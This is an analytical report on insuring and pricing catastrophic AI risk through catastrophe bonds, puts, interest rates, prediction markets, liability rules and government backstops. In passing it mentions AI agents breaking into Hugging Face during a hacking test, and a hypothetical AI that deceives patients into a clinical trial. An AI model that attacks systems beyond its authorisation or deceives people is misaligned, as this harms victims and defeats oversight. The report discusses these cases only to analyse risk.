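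Many holders of catastrophe bonds keep them until they mature. Cyber bonds issued under US Rule 144A can trade freely only among institutions with at least $100 million in securities. If a bond trades twice a year, its last price may be a poor guide to investors' current views. Issuing larger bonds with the same terms every year would help make trading more regular, and Beazley's repeated deals are a step in that direction.

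Investors have little reason to buy AI catastrophe bonds until someone has modelled the risk, but modelling firms have little reason to build an AI disaster model until someone will pay for it. Beazley broke this cycle for cyber risk by spending years preparing a small private bond and then paying a high coupon to establish the market. An AI developer or a government could do the same for AI.

### Losses that arrive with a stock market fall

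Investors like natural-disaster bonds partly because a hurricane seldom causes a lasting fall in share prices. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also lower technology share prices, so investors would lose money on the bond just as the rest of their savings fell in value.

Investors need a higher coupon if the trigger coincides with a fall in their other wealth, even when the chance of a payout stays the same. Suppose a bond has a 2% chance a year of a total loss, and an investor holds only a small amount of it. If the trigger has no connection with the investor's other wealth, a coupon of just over 2% covers the expected loss. Suppose instead that this wealth falls by 30% whenever the trigger occurs. With risk aversion of η = 3 in the formula from Weitzman's theorem, a dollar is then worth 0.7^(−3), or about 2.9 times as much as usual, so the investor would need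 a coupon of about 6%.

Evidence from cyber incidents is mildly encouraging. Pain cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, which found that past incidents had little lasting effect on US share prices. But those incidents did far less than $100 billion of damage, and none made investors doubt the future of an entire industry. AI Frontiers argues that some investors would welcome the link to share prices because they could earn the coupon while betting against technology shares. That bet loses money whenever the shares rise, though.

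### What developers know and investors do not

The best forecasts of next month's hurricanes are public, but an AI developer may know about dangerous behaviour that its investors have never heard of. OpenAI staff, for example, saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had been selling a bond at the time, buyers unaware of those signs could have badly misjudged the risk.

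This could cause adverse selection, as in insurance, with only the riskier developers willing to pay what investors charge. Both AI bond designs include disclosure and independent audits to prevent this. The fall in Beazley's multiples suggests that openness can lower the price, although Beazley was describing ordinary insurance policies. But a developer would have to reveal weaknesses that rivals or attackers could exploit. An audit also goes out of date when the developer trains a new model, so a three-year bond would need repeated audits.

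AI Frontiers argues that even a failed sale would be informative, because a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators assume. But the bonds could also fail to sell because their terms were unclear, they were hard to resell, or investors feared a stock market fall. A failed sale would show that investors wanted a higher return than the developer would pay, but not which of these reasons mattered most.

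### Profiting from a disaster

A trader who would profit from an AI failure might be able to cause one, which isn't possible with a hurricane. Ordinary catastrophe bonds limit this danger because their buyers lose money if the trigger occurs, and the payout goes to the sponsor, which usually has losses of its own. Investors have accepted the risk of a disaster that people cause deliberately. In 2026, they bought a bond that covered the insurer AXA XL for US terrorism, with an expected loss of 2.16% and a coupon of about 6%, according to Artemis. That multiple of expected loss is close to the average for property bonds.

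The danger grows if traders can buy protection without having anything to lose. Suppose a contract pays if a provider's AI service goes down for 12 hours, and protection costs 5% of the payout. A criminal buys $50 million of protection for $2.5 million and spends $1 million on an attack with a 20% chance of success. The expected profit is

0.2 × $50 million − $2.5 million − $1 million = $6.5 million

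The attack would lose money on average if the attacker bought less than about $6.7 million of protection. A limit on each trader's position could therefore help, unless a group of attackers spread their purchases over many accounts.

An insider who learned of a serious fault before the public did could profit by buying protection, without having caused the failure. A developer that sponsored a bond might also not hurry to restore a service that had been down for 11 hours if another hour would trigger a $500 million payout.

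A contract can require the buyer to have suffered a loss before it pays. Some industry-loss contracts already require this, in addition to a large loss across the industry. The rule would stop a criminal with no business at stake from collecting. It would also exclude most speculators, making the market less liquid. The sponsor would still have some incentive to trigger a payout, because a developer that kept its service down for another hour would have a loss to show.

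## What stocks, interest rates and prediction markets can hedge or reveal

Nobody can buy an AI catastrophe bond yet, but people already trade shares, government bonds and contracts on future events. Some of these could work as a hedge, a position that pays out when a feared loss occurs. Their prices could also show how likely investors think an AI disaster is.

### What a claim on disaster is worth

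A claim that pays only in a disaster has value only if its holder survives, the seller can pay, and money is still useful. Leaving interest aside,

value = P(disaster) × payoff × P(holder can collect and use the money | disaster)

Suppose a claim pays $100 if a disaster with a 5% probability occurs, but in 40% of such disasters the holder could not collect or use the money. The claim is worth 0.05 × $100 × 0.6 = $3. Anyone who divided that price by the $100 payoff would estimate the chance of disaster at 3%, which is too low. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody could collect or use the money, so the claim is worth nothing however likely extinction is.

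Prices can also overstate a probability, because a dollar is worth more to people after the disaster has made them poorer. If the disaster cut wealth by 30%, as in the earlier bond example, the same claim would be worth nearly $9.

Economists combine these effects in one formula:

price = E[M × Y]

Here Y is the payoff and M, the stochastic discount factor, is the value today of a dollar in each possible future. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that M is zero after extinction, assuming investors do not care about payments nobody will be alive to receive. Extinction risk therefore cancels out of the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date. If the feared chance of extinction before that date rises from zero to 20%, a $50 claim falls to $40 and a $5 claim falls to $4, but the first is still worth ten times as much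 as the second. This means that comparing the price of a crash hedge with that of a bond cannot reveal how much investors fear extinction.

### The dispute over put options

A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share, or a whole index of shares, at a fixed price until a set date. If the fixed price is K and the market price falls to S, the holder gains

payoff = max(K − S, 0)

A put with K far below today's price is cheap because it pays only in a crash.

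In August 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Mistakes in financial economics*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, that people who fear an AI catastrophe should buy such puts. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and keeping the rest of a portfolio in ordinary investments that gain when prices rise. Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it will kill everyone. Chivers had reasoned that betting against shares would lose money if the economy boomed and would be pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that many bad scenarios include periods of great alarm before everyone dies, and that the puts would pay well during those periods.

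Some critics object that nobody knows when a disaster will come. Cowen answers that buyers do not need ten-year contracts, since they can buy new puts as the old ones expire. But the cost of repeated purchases adds up, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how soon the buyer expects the disaster.

Suppose a one-year put option costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 in a crash. Suppose also that ordinary causes produce a crash in 4% of years, and that 60% of AI disasters would begin with a crash in which the holder could collect.

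| Buyer's estimate of the chance of an AI disaster | Yearly chance of a payout | Average yearly payout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | $4,000 |
| 10% within 20 years | 4.3% | $4,300 |
| 10% within 10 years | 4.6% | $4,600 |
| 10% within 3 years | 6.1% | $6,100 |

Only the buyer who expects a disaster soon makes money on average. The others might still want the put as insurance, because money is worth more after a crash, but so might people who aren't worried about AI.

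AI could also push share prices up for years before anything goes wrong. Suppose an index stands at 100 and someone buys a put that pays if it falls below 70. If the index rises to 250 and then halves to 125, the put pays nothing. A buyer who renewed the put at 70% of the latest price would collect 50, but each renewal would cost more as the index rose. If prices kept rising up to the disaster, no put would pay.

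Yglesias (2026) says in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him investment advice that is optimistic about share prices, such as to buy the chipmaker Nvidia. Cowen does not accept such purchases as a test of belief, because shares normally earn a return even when the buyer's reasons are wrong.

Another critic told Cowen that by the time anyone starts worrying about an AI takeover, AI systems will already control all infrastructure. Cowen replies in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the critic is already worried, and asks why other investors would not catch on as incidents multiplied. The blog Strange Loop Canon argues similarly that people who refuse to trade must believe both that they are right and that they cannot convince anyone else. This is a good objection to people who expect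 the evidence to build up in public, but it has less force against someone who fears a small chance of a sudden disaster, because the put would be worthless in the disaster even if every investor had agreed about the probability.

Index puts are also a poor hedge against a particular company's losses. A direct loss of $100 billion is less than 0.2% of a $60 trillion stock market, so an index put would pay off in System B's disaster only if investors came to fear much more than the direct damage.

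Cowen suspects that worried people don't buy puts because, deep down, they think AI will turn out fairly well. That may be true of some, but someone who sincerely believes in a 10% chance of disaster within 20 years could still decide from the numbers in the table that the put costs too much.

### Why extinction and rapid growth should both raise interest rates

Extinction would make every later payment worthless, including loan repayments. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore look for signs that people expect it in real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation). People save less if they expect to die soon, or if they expect to be much richer soon and want to spend some of that wealth now. In both cases, fewer people lend and the real rate rises.

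The simplest version of the argument uses an equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures impatience and includes the yearly risk of extinction, while σ measures how willing people are to move spending between years. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

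In the original post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AI on the scale of the industrial revolution was unlikely in that period, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. The ten-year US real rate has since risen, reaching about 2.4% in July 2026 (Costa 2026, in the investment newsletter *Macro Update*). That was its highest level in more than two years, but far below 31%.

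A low interest rate is much weaker evidence against outcomes that investors consider possible but unlikely. The table applies the same assumptions to a 30-year loan.

| What investors expect | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of extinction within 30 years | 0.03 percentage points |
| 20% chance of extinction within 30 years | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% after 20 years | 0.3 percentage points |
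| Certainty that growth jumps to 30% after 20 years | 9.7 percentage points |

A small chance of explosive growth has about the same effect on asset prices as an equal chance of extinction, because an extra dollar is worth almost nothing to people who already have plenty. In the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "bliss" and "doom" and show that, in their model, both affect prices in exactly the same way. Even a sharp rise in interest rates would therefore not show which one investors expected.

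### Why interest rates might fall instead

Uncertainty can push rates down, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth follows a lognormal distribution, the formula becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

where Var is the variance of growth. Suppose σ = 0.5 and AI adds 3 percentage points to expected growth, which raises the real rate by 6 points. If AI also raises the standard deviation of growth from near zero to 20%, the last term lowers the rate by 8 points. The rate falls by 2 points overall, even though investors expect faster growth.

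Interest rates also depend on how the gains from AI are shared. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose model allows for differences between households. In the model, growth jumps from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. But in an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca found that rates could rise substantially before transformative AI arrives if each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth at that moment.

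Chow and colleagues accept two further exceptions. If people care only about having more than their neighbours, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. New products could also keep extra spending valuable no matter how rich people become. In both cases, expecting rapid growth would not change the real interest rate, but expecting extinction would still raise it.

### What bond prices did when new models came out

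Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the returns investors earn on bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

In a simple version of the theory, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.098 percentage points, or else lowered the growth they expected by about 0.049 points. If every release had the first effect, 30 of them would have lowered the estimate by 2.9 points, so it must have started at 2.9% or higher unless other news raised it between releases. Andrews and Farboodi call the effects large and the model's assumptions restrictive.

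Lower yields might instead mean that AI makes government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* uses official US budget estimates to show that tax revenue responds much more strongly to growth than spending does. If annual productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by $43 billion. Faster growth would therefore improve the government's finances, so investors might accept a lower yield on its bonds.

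How yields move may also depend on the type of model. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) confirms that yields fall around releases of closed models but finds that they rise around releases of open models, whose weights anyone can download.

The natural rate of interest is the real short-term rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Many estimates of it have risen by about 1 percentage point in the United States since 2020. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Real yields also move for reasons unrelated to AI. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate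 Increases* (2026) reports big jumps after the US tariff announcements and the start of the US–Iran war.

### AI shares as a partial hedge

AI could make typical households poorer even if no AI system fails, by taking over their work while the owners of AI companies collect the gains. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this danger as a "singularity", a sudden and dramatic improvement in AI productivity. According to the preface, AI agents generated the rest of the paper from a human outline and tests, with a few corrections by hand.

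In the model's main example, a singularity raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI shares grow to 3.2 times their previous size, while those from other shares grow to 1.2 times. Because AI shares pay the most when the household most needs money, the household will pay extra for them in advance.

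AI shares are only a partial hedge because markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot trade claims on every possible future. Households cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that are still private or do not yet exist. If they could buy all of these, they could protect themselves fully, and most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear.

The table gives the ratio of share price to yearly dividend when the chance of a singularity is 1% a year.

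| Share of singularities that cause extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares' ratio divided by other shares' ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk narrows the gap because dividends are worthless after extinction. A higher chance of catastrophe can therefore make this hedge cheaper.

The figures follow from the stated assumptions, but the paper's simplified formula would give 76 instead of 26.5 for AI shares in the top row. The formula assumes that AI dividends would grow just as fast in every later singularity, whereas the table allows for slower growth as AI companies take up more of the economy. The preface also warns of an error in a separate result. The finding that households might block AI development that would benefit society overall holds only if there is no extinction risk.

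The high price of AI shares since 2023 fits the model, but it would also fit a belief that AI companies will make large profits. AI shares protect against AI succeeding so well that ordinary workers lose out, but they would probably fall after a disaster like System B's, when an index put might pay.

### Prediction markets on AI disasters

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline. If a contract on an AI disaster costs 5 cents, traders appear to give the disaster a 5% chance. The price would be the most direct measure of disaster risk, but a long deadline, thin trading or a vague question can make it misleading.

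A contract with a distant deadline ties up a trader's money for years. Suppose the deadline is ten years away and safe bonds pay 4% a year. A dollar due in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so a contract with a 5% chance of paying $1 is worth only 3.4 cents. Overpricing is also hard to correct. A trader certain that the disaster will not happen could buy the opposite contract for 95 cents and collect $1 in ten years, but would earn only 0.5% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money, betting against the disaster earns more than a bond only if the disaster contract costs more than 32 cents.

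In a thinly traded market, even an expert can make little money from knowing better. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 2 cents, research shows the true chance is 4%, and only 50,000 contracts are for sale at that price. They cost $1,000 and pay $2,000 on average. A profit of $1,000 years from now would not pay for much research, and someone who wanted to mislead the public could move the price for a similar sum. A company also could not hedge a serious loss in such a market, because sellers would have to set aside $9.8 million until the deadline to provide $10 million of cover at 2 cents per contract.

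Traders also need to know exactly what counts as a disaster. Suppose a contract pays if "an AI system attacks a company without human instructions". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a hacking test that people had set up, so traders could argue about whether the attack qualified. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later, and a market that closed in the meantime might have settled incorrectly.

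Forecasts without money at stake also depend on how the question is worded. Andrews and Farboodi found that some model releases made Metaculus users expect general AI later under one definition, but on average appeared to be good news for AI progress on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040.

Nobody could collect a payout after extinction, so a bet on it has to pay the worried person first. A doubter could pay $100 now, and the worried person could promise to repay a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. If they agreed on a 20% chance of extinction in that time and safe bonds paid 4% a year, the fair repayment would be about $185. This is a loan at 6.3% a year, so the bet works like the interest-rate argument. The doubter also has to trust that the other person will not have spent everything by then.

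### How much calm prices can rule out

Low real interest rates are fairly good evidence that investors do not think explosive growth is nearly certain in the coming decades. They reveal much less about rare disasters. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction would raise the real rate by about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the rise since 2020 that economists are still struggling to explain. Compton's limit of 3 in a million would raise it by 0.0003 points, which is too small to detect.

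Puts have the same limitation. If AI added a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a crash, the $5,000 put in the earlier example would be worth only $100 more. A small difference in what sellers charge for ordinary crashes could easily hide that increase. A jump in put prices right after an AI incident would be more informative, because it would suggest investors had become more worried about a crash.

Prices also depend on what traders know. A calm market in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in would have been no evidence that the agents were safe, because outside investors did not know about the warning signs inside OpenAI.

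## Liability rules and public backstops for uninsured losses

Insurers, bond investors and financial markets so far offer little cover for the largest AI losses. Liability law can make a developer pay for the harm it causes, but only until its money runs out. After that, victims bear the loss unless the government covers it.

### Harms larger than the firm

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected cost is $1 billion a year. A court cannot collect more than the developer owns, so a developer worth $50 billion has an expected loss of at most $50 million a year, or 5% of the total. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

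A safeguard that halved the chance of this disaster would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $25 million. If it cost $100 million a year, it would be well worth having, but the developer would lose money on it. A safeguard that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save the developer nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* concludes that ordinary damages are ineffective at regulating risks this large.

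The 5% figure could understate the gap. A company's market value mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster could wipe those out before any court ruled. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) therefore measures the limit by the company's liquidation value.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence that firms took less care when they could not pay for the damage. Managers still have other reasons to avoid killing people, including conscience and reputation.

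### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish bad conduct. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using them to charge developers for disasters too large to compensate. The developer would pay when a smaller, related harm reached court.

One of Weil's examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives patients into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it is misaligned, and the developer could not have been confident in advance that the harm would stay this small. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

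S = N × (Cp / Ct) × (Ep / Ea)

N is the expected uninsurable harm at the time the developer trained or released the system. Cp is the plaintiff's compensation, and Ct is the total compensable harm the system was expected to cause. Ep measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve such injuries also halve the uninsurable risk, Ep is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10%, Ep is 0.2. Ea is the average of this figure over all compensable harm.

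Suppose N is the $1 billion from the earlier example and Ct is $100 million. Half of Ct comes from deceived patients, with a link of 1, and half from mixed-up medical records, with a link of 0.2, so the average link is 0.6.

| Plaintiff | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived patient | $2 million | $33.3 million |
| Patient with mixed-up records | $2 million | $6.7 million |

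If 25 patients of each kind win their cases, the punitive damages add up to $1 billion, the full expected cost of the uninsurable risk. Preventing some of the injuries would reduce the expected total only if it also reduced the risk of disaster.

But the smaller harm may never happen. If its chance is 1 in 10, the punitive damages must total $10 billion when it happens for the developer to pay $1 billion on average. At 1 in 100, they would have to total $100 billion, twice what the developer is worth. The developer can pay the full charge only if the chance of a near miss reaching court is at least 2%. Weil also suggests courts could estimate Ct from the harm actually done. That would fix the total at $1 billion whenever a near miss occurred, so the developer would pay too little on average unless a near miss was certain.

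Developers might also prevent the injuries that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this objection and replies that courts should give heavy weight to the link between the injury and the uninsurable risk. This would discourage superficial fixes if some injuries still occurred, but a developer that prevented every visible injury would never be sued. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings.

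In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. He also expects courts' estimates to vary widely, and thinks developers might see good lawyers as a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil replies that specialists could test whether a model is able to cause a catastrophe by each route, and how likely it would be to do so. Juries would then choose a figure within the range of reasonable expert estimates. With current methods, though, that range could easily span a factor of 100, which would put N anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion.

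### When compulsory insurance reduces risk

An insurer charges premiums whether or not a near miss occurs. Developers have a reason to take more care if doing so lowers their premiums. In a 2025 article, Trout examines when this incentive outweighs the moral hazard that insurance creates.

He argues that insurers can reduce harm where companies would otherwise take too little care, and where the insurer has both the means and a financial reason to correct this. The potential is greatest for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers, because those people cannot influence the company by refusing to buy its product.

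Specialised insurers tend to be better at reducing risk than general ones. American Nuclear Insurers covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. Insurers are less effective when they compete hard for customers, because a rival can offer a lower price to a company that another insurer's advice has made safer. Government compensation funds with flat charges are even less effective. For example, an oil company that pays a fixed tax per barrel into a spill fund saves nothing on that tax by preventing spills.

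Trout compares two versions of an insurance requirement for AI.

| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Captives, which insure only their parent company | Allowed | Barred |
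| Likely response | Insurers wait for claims data | A specialised insurer studies the risk in advance |

Trout favours the narrow version, but a $2 billion policy does little about a $1 trillion disaster. At a 0.1% chance a year, the expected annual claim is only $2 million, and a developer worth $50 billion could pay the first $2 billion itself. Trout's case depends more on other reasons developers take too little care, such as the race for customers, overconfident founders, and safety research that partly benefits rivals. An insurer with $2 billion at stake could demand safeguards and pay for research that helps all its customers.

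Private insurers would probably not sell this much cover voluntarily. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6% to 10% of the limit a year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year.

### A mutual owned by developers

Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its policyholders own. AI developers would insure one another through it, lend it engineers and keep any surplus. If they failed to set one up, the government could force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, though premiums would probably be higher. The nuclear industry uses both kinds of insurer.

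A mutual with five members would not spread risk well, especially if their models shared weaknesses. Trout accepts that pooling is not very effective for such risks, and expects the benefit to come from inspection and research. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), he argues that a mutual would be independent enough to act as a check because no single developer would control its board. Shared control protects against one reckless member, but not against a belief that all the members hold.

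A mutual could also have a reason to keep safety standards low. Under a negligence rule, developers pay only if they fail to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer covering the whole industry could limit claims by discouraging improvements that would raise this standard. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) instead recommends strict liability, under which the developer pays even if nobody proves carelessness. The proposal would limit how much the developer owes and protect other companies in the supply chain from lawsuits.

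Schwarcz and Wolff, who criticize cyber insurers' record on security, doubt that insurers can tell which AI companies are safer. Trout replies that premiums based on rough measures, such as a company's size and how widely customers use its models, would still rise with the amount of risky activity. Insurers could also refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections. But a premium based only on size would encourage a developer to do less rather than to work more safely.

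Weil also supports compulsory insurance, but thinks premiums would be accurate only for losses the insurer could pay. An insurer that could pay no more than $100 billion of a $1 trillion loss has as little reason as the developer to worry about the other $900 billion. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and have the government monitor the most extreme risks.

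For larger losses, Weil suggests making every leading developer pay a share of the damages from a catastrophe that any of them causes. Five developers worth $50 billion each could together pay claims of up to $250 billion, a quarter of the $1 trillion. Each would also have a reason to watch the others. But the disaster could cut the value of all five companies at once, and a careful developer might have to pay for a rival's recklessness.

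### Government as the insurer of last resort

Only a government could credibly promise to pay hundreds of billions of dollars. Under Trout's 2024 proposal, a public insurer would make this promise, and developers that trained models using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. If the fees matched the expected harm, the developer in the example would pay $1 billion a year, and halving the risk would save it $500 million instead of $25 million.

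The government would base the fees on a survey of experts, including developers' staff. The survey would use Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays respondents more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 10% of the others will call a disaster likely, and 20% do, those who gave that answer earn a reward. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly, provided most of the others do too.

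Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, because they pay the fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and making sure most survey respondents are independent. The fees would still be wrong if the experts shared a mistake. If they put the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the fees would be $100 million, a tenth of what they should be. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

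He would use some of the money to match developers' spending on safety research, with larger matches for projects that more developers support. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If a single developer gives $100 million, the government adds nothing. If four give $25 million each, the project gets $400 million, of which the government pays $300 million. Developers could abuse this by arranging to fund one another's projects, so the scheme would need rules against collusion.

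Governments cannot compensate anyone for human extinction either. The fee could still discourage it, because developers pay before the disaster.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

When the nuclear power industry began, private insurers would not cover plants on their own. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a system of federal support that now has three layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the traditional insurers' layer at about $500 million and the nuclear industry's collective layer at about $13 billion, with the government responsible for the rest. After an accident at one reactor, the operators of all the others must contribute to the industry's layer.

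The table applies layers of that size to larger losses.

| Total loss | Insurers | Industry | Left for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | none |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $86.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $986.5 billion |

According to the blueprint, the act gave insurers the confidence to enter the market and take on more of the risk than they otherwise would have. It also gave electricity companies enough cover to invest in nuclear power. The government has so far collected slightly more from the system than it has paid out, but that is weak evidence of how much a rare disaster would cost.

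Trout reports that critical incidents at US plants have fallen more than tenfold and attributes much of the decline to insurers' inspections and safety ratings. Regulators and the operators' inspections of one another also helped, and there is no comparable group of uninsured US plants, so the insurers' effect is hard to isolate.

Insurers seem to have judged nuclear risk better than the government did. In the 1970s, they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, or once every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors. The latest government estimate at the time was once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once every 200 years for the same fleet. Trout says only the insurers' estimate turned out to be within the right order of magnitude.

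The government's fees were a weaker incentive for safety. The government based each fee on the plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, according to Trout. Many insurers then stopped covering terrorism, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought them back by committing the government to share the cost of very large attacks. Weil gives the programme's limit as $100 billion of insurance payouts a year. That is about three times insurers' losses from the 2001 attacks, but a tenth of the $1 trillion AI disaster.

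The act increased the supply of insurance more than it improved safety. The blueprint calls the programme a "straight subsidy", unlike the nuclear system, and cites evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. The act did make insurers model attacks they had previously ignored. A subsidy that weakened AI developers' incentives to reduce risk could do more damage, because developers can change how they train and test their models, whereas the owner of an office building can do little to stop a terrorist group.

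With no backstop ready, the loss of insurance also added to the economic damage from the attacks. The blueprint puts the total economic cost at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and destroyed property account for about $56 billion. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour. The blueprint does not estimate how much the loss of insurance added.

### The backstops proposed for AI

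Three proposals would use private money to cover losses before government money, but they divide the losses differently. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) draws on insurance for crops, floods, nuclear power and terrorism.

| Proposal | Private and industry layers | Government's role |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Each company's own share, then payments from the whole industry after a disaster | Pays losses above the industry's share |
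| *Underwriting the Agent Economy* | Insurers, a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and liability shared across the industry | Pays the excess and sets conditions in return |
| Stetler | Compulsory liability insurance, plus an industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses | Reinsures extreme losses |

Stetler's pool would cover recurring losses, while the industry money in the other two proposals would help pay for a catastrophe. Taxpayers would start paying sooner under Stetler's plan unless the compulsory policies were very large. The plan would also give developers less reason to worry about one another's most dangerous mistakes.

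Under the blueprint, the government would ask for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure or payments into a public fund. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

CSIS says the blueprint sketches AI coverage layers of roughly $500 million and the low tens of billions of dollars. However, the blueprint's chapter on AI catastrophes gives $500 million and $13 billion as the figures for nuclear power, and calls the proportions of its AI coverage tower "illustrative". The nuclear figures are therefore not an estimate of how much coverage AI needs.

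CSIS also wants Congress to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies the disaster. A vague AI backstop could leave victims waiting for years, as happened after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which CSIS cites as a warning. Insurers of the drug company Merck argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the two sides did not settle their dispute over about $1.4 billion until January 2024.

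CSIS proposes first collecting data on AI incidents and finding out which losses private insurers will not cover. Insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because a market will develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that the backstop would then never pay out and would cost nothing. Even so, a free guarantee could encourage risk-taking before any disaster occurred.

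### Free and priced guarantees

A badly designed backstop could make the original problem worse. If five developers adopted layers as large as the nuclear ones, and the government assumed all liability above them for free, the $50 billion developer would owe $500 million through its insurance and $2.6 billion as its fifth of the industry layer. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, its expected cost would fall from $50 million a year to about $3 million, or 0.3% of the expected harm.

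Without a backstop, though, victims of the $1 trillion disaster could recover at most $50 billion from the developer, or 5% of their losses. The government would probably step in anyway. Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to refuse victims relief or let a critical industry collapse, so developers already have a free, unwritten guarantee. An explicit programme could at least charge them for it.

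Charging in advance is politically difficult because developers would lobby for low fees. The nuclear and terrorism programmes both failed to charge companies based on how careful they were. Trout recommends an expiry date, or rules that make private companies take on more of the risk as they become able to.

The best version of a public backstop would keep developers liable up to the value of their assets and charge them a fee for the risk of losses beyond that, with the fee falling as they reduced the risk. Even a fee set ten times too low could help. The developer in the example would pay $100 million a year, and halving the risk would save it $50 million on the fee, twice the $25 million it saves under liability alone. A flat fee of $100 million would raise money for victims but give the developer no extra incentive to reduce the risk.

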